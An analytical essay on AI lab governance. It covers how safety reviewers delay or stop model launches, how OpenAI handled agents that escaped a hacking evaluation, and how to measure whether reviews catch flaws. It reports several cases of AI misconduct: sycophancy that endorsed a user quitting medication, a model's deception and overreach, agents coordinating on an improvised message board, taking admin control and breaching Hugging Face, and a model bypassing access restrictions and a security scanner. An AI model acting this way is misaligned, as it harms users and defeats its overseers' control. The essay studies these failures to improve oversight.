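After finding a danger, a reviewer still has to get the launch stopped. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because its current and former directors had to testify in court. In one case, a partner launched a model before the safety review. In another, OpenAI launched an update although some of its testers had doubts. The company has also delayed several models and cancelled one.

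### A launch that didn't wait for the review

Microsoft reportedly tested a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the model. The skipped review came up in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified about what may be a separate incident. She said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the safety board's review before its launch in India. Business Insider's account may merge two events, since Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, describes the GPT-4 Turbo allegation without mentioning India.

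These accounts come from Musk's side of the case. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, $1,500 an hour. Assuming their allegations were true, he said directors could not accept a launch without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, because nobody can rely on a model being safe until someone has checked it. If staff face no consequences for skipping the review of a harmless model, they may also skip the next review.

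Microsoft ran Bing, so it could presumably release the model to users without going through the safety board. The board's power to refuse approval mattered only if somebody asked for approval first. If McCauley's account is accurate, the GPT-4 Turbo launch had a different weakness, which was that the executive who wanted to launch could announce that the rule did not apply, and colleagues had to ask the lawyers whether that was true.

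### A launch despite the testers' doubts

OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update that it finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, but the update still made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

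The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of users' feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change rewarded the model in training for responses that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour.

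| Evidence | What it covered | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Whether they liked it because it flattered them |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in long hands-on sessions | Some said it "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy |

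OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users seeking dangerous help. It used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI does not name the people who weighed the evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the approval process and who authorised the release among the open questions.

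The user trial deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the trial measured the same thing, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. Because only the testers judged the model by a different standard, their unease deserved more weight than one dissenting report out of three normally would.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Users reported that ChatGPT had praised absurd business ideas and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

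OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It said it would block a release over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, and that no outsider had verified them.

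### Would a central panel have stopped the update?

A central panel with the same evidence and the same rules would probably have launched the update too. It would have seen two favourable sets of numbers and a vague worry about the model's personality, which wasn't yet an established reason to block a launch. Groups also tend to focus on what all their members know, so the panel would probably have paid more attention to the test scores, which everyone could read, than to the feeling that something was off, which only the testers had.

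A panel with broader membership might have asked a better question. OpenAI already had researchers studying how models mirror users and how people come to rely on them emotionally, but their work was not part of the launch process. One of them might have recognised what was bothering the testers. The problem also seems to have come from several changes interacting, and someone who sees the whole system is more likely to notice an interaction than people who each worked on one change.

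OpenAI could also have run another test before deciding whether to launch or withhold the update. Suppose 10 percent of updates are bad, and expert testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the bad ones and 20 percent of the good ones. (All figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) Their unease raises the chance that an update is bad from 10 to 25 percent. If a further test would catch 80 percent of bad updates, running it whenever the testers are uneasy would prevent a bad launch one time in five. Ignoring false alarms, the test is worthwhile if a bad launch is more than five times as bad as the delay.

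Delaying a personality update by a few days does little harm, so the test would have been worth running even without hindsight. The team responsible for the update could have ordered the test as easily as a central panel, so in this case the rule for handling doubts mattered more than who applied it.

### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also said that the committee's questions and requests for data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

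This is good evidence that directors can change a release date at OpenAI. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI made them safer in the meantime. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has objected only when they mostly agreed with it.

The committee's power to halt a release dates from October 2025, when OpenAI finished restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. OpenAI agreed to this power, which the Preparedness Framework does not mention, to win the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, and directors deciding such matters may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI has not published the contract, so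 outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

### The model OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala explains in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported its actions.

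Jain, speaking for OpenAI, did not say who decided to scrap Astra 6.1. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI apparently acted without a government order. The Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, so Altman or his delegate presumably made it. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, and Kolter's committee may have insisted on it. If neither did, the executives held back on their own, and the case is weak evidence that a reviewer can restrain them.

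The decision fits the promises OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. In April 2025, a poor result on a deception test did not normally block a launch, but seventeen months later, poor results on similar questions contributed to the cancellation of a flagship model. A written rule that deception can block a release gives reviewers firmer grounds for objecting than an impression, even if they have no veto.

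OpenAI had other reasons for caution. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company had recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so withholding the update was a smaller loss than having no new model at all. But the older model raised safety concerns too. Jackson cites a UK AI Security Institute report, published the same day, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

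Still, the cancellation had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company announced it the day before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

Reviewers can also get a release delayed instead of cancelled. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra and expanded its safety testing because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released the model in September. Anthropic restricted a release instead, initially offering Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. A reviewer who can impose a delay or a restricted release will probably object more readily than one who can only ask for a cancellation.

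### Giving reviewers control of the release

The surest way to prevent a repeat of the Indian test is to build the approval into the release system. A lab can set up its servers to block a model's public release without an electronic signature from the reviewers. The signature should cover the exact model, instructions and filters that the reviewers examined, so that a later change to any of them needs a new signature.

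A partner with its own copy of the model needs the same lock on its servers, and the lab has to require that in the contract. Engineers who maintain the lock could still bypass it, so the system should alert the directors whenever someone does.

The power to block a release also protects users better than the power to reverse one, because reversal takes time. OpenAI wanted to withdraw the GPT-4o update as soon as it understood the problem, but the rollback finished about four days after the rollout did. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

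### Protecting reviewers from the people they refuse

The lock does little good if the head of the product group can replace whoever controls it. Reviewers therefore need a manager outside that group, and directors should have to agree before anyone dismisses a reviewer or cuts a reviewer's pay. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks this protection, since company leadership appoints its members for one-year terms.

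Reviewers also need a way to speak to directors without going through the chief executive. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, and that the directors came to doubt what Altman told them. If the directors had received reports directly from the safety board, they would have depended less on anyone's account of whether a launch required review.

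The directors also need some independence. In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second but had not yet done so. Two directors who had recently joined both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. They might be less willing to delay a product their own businesses want, though this doesn't mean they would approve a dangerous model.

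A lab can also lose the staff who produce the evidence. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that the company had eliminated both of its teams devoted to long-term AI safety, and that about half of Campbell's own team left rather than take other jobs there. A central review body can keep all its formal powers through such a change and still lose the people who would have warned it about risks.

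### Time to look, and a record of the answer

Executives can weaken a review by giving it too little time, even if they never overrule it. Georgetown Law cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. A reviewer who gets the results two days before a public launch has to either approve the release in a hurry or cause an embarrassing delay.

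A minimum review period would help, provided it starts only when the evidence is complete and pauses while the reviewers wait for an answer. A team that wants to launch on time would then have a reason to answer quickly. Kolter's testimony suggests that such a rule would give reviewers considerable influence, because the committee's requests for information delayed more models than its formal objections did.

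If an executive overrules the reviewers, the lab should publish the reviewers' recommendation, who overruled it and why. It could leave out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI volunteered its account of the GPT-4o decision only after the update had failed in public, and Kolter described the committee's two delays while testifying in a lawsuit. If the testers had been wrong about GPT-4o, the public would probably never have heard that they were overruled. So the public can't judge how often OpenAI's executives overrule a warning, or how often they are right to do so.

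The prospect of a public record might lead an executive to press reviewers to withdraw an objection before it becomes formal. Keeping each reviewer's first written judgement would make this harder, because an auditor could later compare it with the final recommendation. The lab should also publish how many objections reviewers raised and how many they withdrew.

### Can a part-time committee do the job?

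Not For Private Gain doubts that the Safety and Security Committee can oversee OpenAI properly. Its members are all part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support their oversight. The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but the agreement setting out this support is not public. The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $200 billion, so a lack of money would be an unconvincing reason for not hiring staff.

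The critics also question whether the committee hears about problems in time. Warning signs had been appearing inside OpenAI for two months before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, but that came after the break-in.

At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain cites this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's duty of oversight. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than the critics think.

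A defender of the committee could reply that directors don't need to repeat the company's tests. They can ask hard questions and refuse approval until they get good answers, as Kolter says they have done. But directors need enough knowledge to ask good questions and enough time to read the evidence. A committee of four members who each gave it two days a month would have 96 working days a year, or roughly four and a half person-months. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on that one document.

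The critics seem right that the committee needs its own staff, even if it has used its power well so far. Its approval would mean much more if it had a few full-time employees who could see raw test results and incident logs and had no duties to the product group. They should report to the committee's chair, because staff on loan from the corporation would eventually return to managers whose launches they had questioned.

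### The case for letting leaders decide

Safety reviewers see only part of what matters in a release. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. A reviewer judged only on accidents would tend to choose the lazier model. Someone also has to weigh the benefits to users, and a chief executive is better placed to do so.

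Ordinary principles of governance also support this view. Schizer, though testifying for Musk, told the court that a nonprofit's directors oversee the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it themselves, and can dismiss a chief executive who fails to advance the mission. If a committee decided every release, it would be managing the company, and the chief executive could fairly refuse blame for the results.

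A veto can also slow down a repair. Late on that Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI hurriedly changed ChatGPT's instructions while the model was live. A lock that required a full review of every change would have left users with the flattering version for longer. The lock should let staff restore a previously approved version without a new signature. It should also let them make emergency fixes, but those fixes need a review the next day because a hurried change can cause a new problem.

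The value of letting the chief executive overrule a refusal depends on what the executive knows that the reviewers don't. Suppose a panel blocks 15 of a lab's 200 cases, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. Overruling 7 of the 15 refusals at random would reduce the share of dangerous cases blocked from 80 percent to about 43 percent on average. An executive who could identify the 7 false alarms and overrule only those would keep that share at 80 percent, and no safe case would stay blocked.

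It is hard to pick out the safe models among those blocked, because more than half of the blocked models in this example are dangerous. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an executive needs evidence that lowers the chance of danger from 53 percent to about 2 percent before overriding a block. That evidence must be about 57 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Proof that the panel tested the wrong version might be strong enough, but a rival's launch date is not evidence of safety.

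The chief executive should need the directors' agreement to overrule the reviewers' refusal to approve a release that could cause severe or irreversible harm. For a reversible update, the chief executive can reasonably overrule the reviewers without the directors' agreement, as long as the decision and the reasons go on the record. This limits the company's leaders only where a mistake could be catastrophic.

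Jackson argues that no private company should decide whether its own potentially dangerous model is safe enough to release. OpenAI may have made the right choice about GPT-6.1 Astra, but competitors that are behind have strong incentives to release models despite safety concerns. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether to allow their release. A government reviewer would be independent of the product group and could hold all the companies to one standard, which a lab's own veto cannot do. It would still depend on the lab for much of its evidence, as the Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing, so it would need internal reviewers who are free to tell it what they know.

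## Reviewing risky research and internal use

Blocking a model's public release doesn't prevent harm it causes before the lab tries to release it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that only a few staff used and OpenAI never planned to release, so no release review would have examined it.

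A model can also be riskier during testing than after release, because testers switch off safeguards to find out what it can do without them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model tried to compromise the computer systems around it during a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. A reviewer who examines only the customer version therefore misses the riskier version, which staff have already run.

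Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold. By August 2026, the company acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

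### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the July incident. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, or whether the team could have stopped the work on its own.

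On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that its agents were also using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

On July 5, after an internal service failed, responders found much stronger evidence. Agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. The next day, OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7, before the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents knew about the message board or understood why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart.

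The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's investigators to their own agents. On July 20 they connected the two events and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on July 21.

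OpenAI's two accounts, both published on August 26, differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake. CrowdStrike, a security firm, validated key findings, but the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the models' behaviour rather than the staff's decisions.

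### Would a central body have been faster?

One explanation for the delay is that the people who saw the danger had too little authority and context. The responders in June could attribute the behaviour to the test itself, since a hacking test should produce some hacking. If they had known that another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier, they would have had more reason to suspect a general problem with the agents. Each group could also assume that someone else was dealing with it. OpenAI has since promised to clarify "decision rights" for such incidents, which suggests that staff were unsure who could stop a test.

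The other explanation is that a central body would have been just as slow. By July 5 the responders had proof of a serious intrusion, and OpenAI still restarted the tests two days later. The repairs addressed how the agents had got in, but not why they kept trying. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because the company underestimated what it could do. A central panel would probably have relied on the same estimate.

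A central body also needs time to act. OpenAI had about 46 days between the first sighting, around May 26, and the start of the break-in on July 11. The break-in began 14 days after the June alert and 4 days after the restart. A committee that met monthly could have discussed the May sighting, but might well have met too late to act on the June alert or the restart.

The first explanation seems to fit May and June better, and the second fits July. Stopping a test for a day didn't require understanding the message board, but judging whether a restart was safe required putting together the May sighting, the June alert and the July repairs, which apparently nobody did. A lab should therefore let any responder stop a run, but let only a central body with the complete record restart it.

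Pausing is usually cheap. Suppose a two-day pause costs $200,000 and would prevent an escape that costs $50 million. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) The pause is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 0.4 percent. Pausing for 25 alerts in a year would cost $5 million, a tenth of the cost of one escape.

A local right to stop also works better when the people who use it have some protection. If an on-call engineer interrupts an important test unnecessarily and the research team complains to the engineer's manager, the engineer may hesitate the next time. The central body can help by recording pauses that turn out to be unnecessary as a normal part of testing.

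### New rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI is centralising its response to such incidents, partly because the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security problems. It plans to define severity levels and the response each requires, and to specify which teams must take part. It will also decide in advance who can pause the work, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

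A central response team can be on call at night and act within minutes, while a central review committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, reads evidence and makes recommendations. The group existed throughout the summer, but neither account describes anyone consulting it before the break-in. The technical report mentions it only in connection with the investigation and the repairs.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. However, a responder who knows what triggered an alert could easily mistake it for a false positive. The June alert came from a hacking evaluation, but it was also a real warning. The rule should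 make clear that knowing the source of an alert is not enough to dismiss it.

The rule also depends on a monitor to raise the alert. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of its models in many large training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident. A day's notice also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI already had a warning on June 27, two weeks before the break-in.

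Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent more computing power, according to Constantin. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model uses tools in training or evaluation and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models involved in the incident. A research team with a fixed computing budget has a good reason to leave the monitor off, so the lab should set this rule centrally, even if the team decides everything else about the experiment.

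### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI handled another internal model better. The company had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then allowed limited internal use, monitored it, and found problems that its tests had missed because those tests suited models that work for shorter periods.

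In one internal evaluation, the model tried to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on external access, whereas earlier models had given up. In another case, the model evaded a security scanner that had blocked it and told the user it had done so.

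OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is modest evidence, because OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases and the model did not always try the same thing again.

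The pause was easier here than in July because few people had access and the company was already watching for problems. OpenAI could also withdraw access without analyzing why the model misbehaved. It does not say who made the decision, so it is unclear whether a central body or the model's own team deserves the credit. Still, the case shows that a lab can give up a useful tool. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI employee who found it encouraging that the company took down a "well loved" system even though this hindered its own research somewhat.

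Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but warned against fixing one symptom after another without finding the underlying problem. OpenAI's new tests come from failures it has already seen, so they may do little to reveal new kinds of failure. Reviewers deciding whether to restore access should ask for evidence from new situations as well as replays of the old ones.

A pause also can't undo harm that has already spread outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries cited it. One of them came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. The spread of a better training method harmed nobody, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had published customers' private data.

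OpenAI published its account of the paused long-running model on July 20, the day its investigators connected other agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It had restored access to the model several weeks earlier with a new monitor, but the hacking evaluations had none. A central body that received reports from both projects could have asked why only one had a monitor. This is a strong argument for sending incident reports to one place, even if teams keep the power to stop their own work.

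### A safety case before training

An earlier edition of METR's comparison of safety policies found that all three policies it covered set conditions for halting development as well as deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Someone has to judge whether those conditions are met, and a safety case can give that person a specific argument to examine.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as a way to defend deploying a system in a particular setting. Training needs a different argument. The system does not exist yet, so the lab has to show that it can contain and observe whatever emerges, including abilities it did not predict. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

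OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on training safety describe a fairly demanding procedure, according to Bu Shuqing's (卜) summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case covers how the lab trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another staff member then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

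On paper, this gives safety leaders more power over training than they have over releases under the Preparedness Framework, where the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. Giving a veto to a research executive who wants the run to go ahead does no direct harm, because a veto can only stop a run. But three vetoes will add little if all the leaders read the same document and share the same assumptions. The chief scientist, who would hold one of the three, has said that the company underestimated the model in July.

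The dissenting report is more likely to reveal something new. A dissenter who works for the manager of the training run has a reason to be gentle, so the lab should choose someone from outside the training team. That person will need time and the raw evidence.

Bu reports several further rules:

- A senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews.
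- Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
- Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- If staff discover a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

The last rule would have been useful on July 5, when responders discovered such a flaw. Before a restart, someone would have had to revise the argument for why the tests were safe, as well as repair the service. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects them to change, so nobody can yet judge how well they work.

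A single review before training also can't cover an ability that appears halfway through. If a dangerous ability is equally likely to emerge on any day and the lab tests for it every 30 days, the model will have had it for an average of 15 days before the next test. Testing every 10 days reduces this to 5. The agents in July broke into another company within four days of the restart, so even frequent tests would have been too far apart without continuous monitoring.

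### Before staff get access

OpenAI now reviews models before staff use and again before release. During research, the lab contains the model. During staff use, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, it must also guard against misuse by customers.

Internal use poses particular risks even if every employee means well. Employees may give a model access to company code and passwords, and a lab may let it help build the next model. Reviewers at this stage should therefore focus more on what the model can access than on what a malicious user might ask it.

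Neither of the new stage reviews would clearly have stopped the two incidents.

| Control | Research model in the July incident | Paused long-running model |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Would never have examined it | Too late, because staff were already using it |
| Review before staff use | Might not have applied, because the model was still in research | Would probably have passed it, because the tests missed the problem |
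| Safety case for training | Could have helped if it also covered evaluations | Could have required monitoring, but might have relied on the same tests |
| Monitoring with power to pause | Was not running on the evaluations | Revealed the problem and led to a pause |

The cases in the table support monitoring, but partly because both models caused trouble that a monitor could see. A model that behaved well until it had wide access would be harder to catch this way. Besides approving or rejecting the model, a review before staff use should still set the number of users, the systems the model can reach, who will watch it and who can withdraw access. Reviewers can relax these conditions as evidence accumulates, as OpenAI did when it restored only limited access to the long-running model.

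At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer can block staff from using a model before that use begins, though the fuller analysis may come only afterward. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. Such a rule needs a clear definition of "large-scale", since DeepMind's Gemini safety case did not clearly define even "internal deployment".

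### What biologists refer to national reviewers

Biologists in the United States have divided similar decisions between local and national reviewers since the 1970s. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health require a biosafety committee at any institution that receives the agency's money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Like IRBs, these committees are usually local. Each has at least five members, including two from outside the institution.

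The guidelines exempt some types of experiment, let others begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, and require the committee's approval before the rest can start. A few also need national approval, for example deliberately giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control.

An auditor can check compliance with such a rule fairly easily, because it depends on the kind of experiment and not on how worried the researcher is. An AI lab could write a similar list of experiments that need central review, which might include every hacking test with safeguards switched off and every experiment in which agents share a service that can reach the internet. With that list, the July evaluation would have gone to the central body before it started, even though the team running it considered it routine.

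*Dual-use research* is work that could help people do harm as well as good. A federal policy issued in May 2024 asked researchers to identify such work, their institutions to confirm it and the funding agency to review it. Experiments that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic needed a further review by the agency's parent department. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. Officials did not issue a replacement by the deadline.

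The 2024 policy had the same weakness as Meta's questionnaire, because a case reached the higher reviewers only if the person doing the work recognised it. A 2022 dispute at Boston University showed what can go wrong. Researchers there combined parts of two coronavirus strains with the approval of their local biosafety committee. Officials at the federal institute that funded some of the team's work said the university had not told them about the experiment. The university replied that it had no duty to tell them, because it had paid for the experiment itself.

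The local committee may have judged the safety of that experiment correctly. But national officials could not assess it themselves until the work was done, and because the referral rule depended on who funded the work, people could dispute whether the officials should have been told. Such a rule would work even worse for AI, because the largest labs mostly fund their own research. A list of experiments that always need referral would reduce these disputes.

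### Models that never reach the market

European law has a similar gap. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A lab that trains a very capable model but never places it on that market may therefore have no duties under those rules.

The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, narrow this gap. Under them, a company can't claim that its model is purely internal if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects people's rights. This leaves some hard cases, such as a model that writes much of the code for a commercial product or helps train a smaller model that customers use. Once a company puts one of the most capable models on the market, it must also assess the risks from developing it.

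GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part in the July incident, is on sale. The research model that did most of the damage was for internal use only, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models may be harder to apply to it.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers' published frameworks to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that pose this risk. The July agents seem to fit that description because they circumvented OpenAI's controls. But "in some cases" lets the company decide which internal models count. A lab's referral rule should instead depend on what a model can do and which systems it can reach, whether or not the lab plans to sell it.

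## Measuring whether the review catches failures

A run of releases without a disaster is weak evidence that a lab's review works, even though it is the easiest evidence to cite.

Suppose a lab has made 20 releases with no serious failure. (Figures in this section's worked examples are invented unless they come from a named source.) If each release fails independently with probability p, the chance of 20 clean releases is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the lab can't rule out a failure rate of about one in seven.

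A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives nearly the same answer. After n clean releases, the upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. For 20 releases that is 15 percent, and a lab would need about 300 clean releases to show that fewer than one in 100 fails. The rule comes from taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n.

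The record is even weaker evidence about the reviewers, because most releases would have been safe without them. If 5 percent of proposals are dangerous, a lab with no review has a 36 percent chance that 20 proposals in a row are harmless. A review that catches 70 percent of dangerous proposals raises the chance of a clean record to 74 percent, and one that catches 85 percent raises it to 86 percent. Twenty releases are too few to tell these two reviews apart.

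A clean record can also omit failures that nobody noticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that, in that report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier.

### Planting known flaws

A lab can put known flaws into review files and count how many the reviewers find, rather than wait for real failures. For example, a file might present last month's model's test results as this month's, or say that a filter in the product was on when it was off.

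To tell two catch rates c₁ and c₂ apart, the number of planted flaws needed for each arrangement is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₁ − c₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For catch rates of 0.70 and 0.85, n is 118, or about 120. Testing both arrangements on the same flaws can reduce this to about 70, but only if the weaker arrangement rarely finds a flaw that the stronger one misses.

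The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At that depth, reviewing 120 files would take 40 person-years for each arrangement. Putting four flaws in each file reduces the number of files by less than a factor of four, because a reviewer who is tired that day may miss all four. If the correlation between flaws in the same file is 0.2, the lab needs 1.6 times as many flaws, or about 190 in 48 files. In practice, the lab would have to use short extracts or much quicker reviews, and the results would then describe only quick reviews.

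To count false alarms, the lab also needs files without planted flaws. It needs about 200 of them for each arrangement to distinguish a false alarm rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent.

The method's biggest weakness is that people can plant only dangers they already understand. Reviewers can therefore score high and still have blind spots that they share with the test's designers. Reviewers may also look harder if they know a test is under way, so the flawed files should arrive unannounced among ordinary ones. Someone outside the review should be responsible for removing them before they affect a real decision.

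The test probably overstates how well team sign-off in particular catches flaws, because a team loses nothing by finding a planted flaw in a practice file, whereas finding one in its own product delays its launch.

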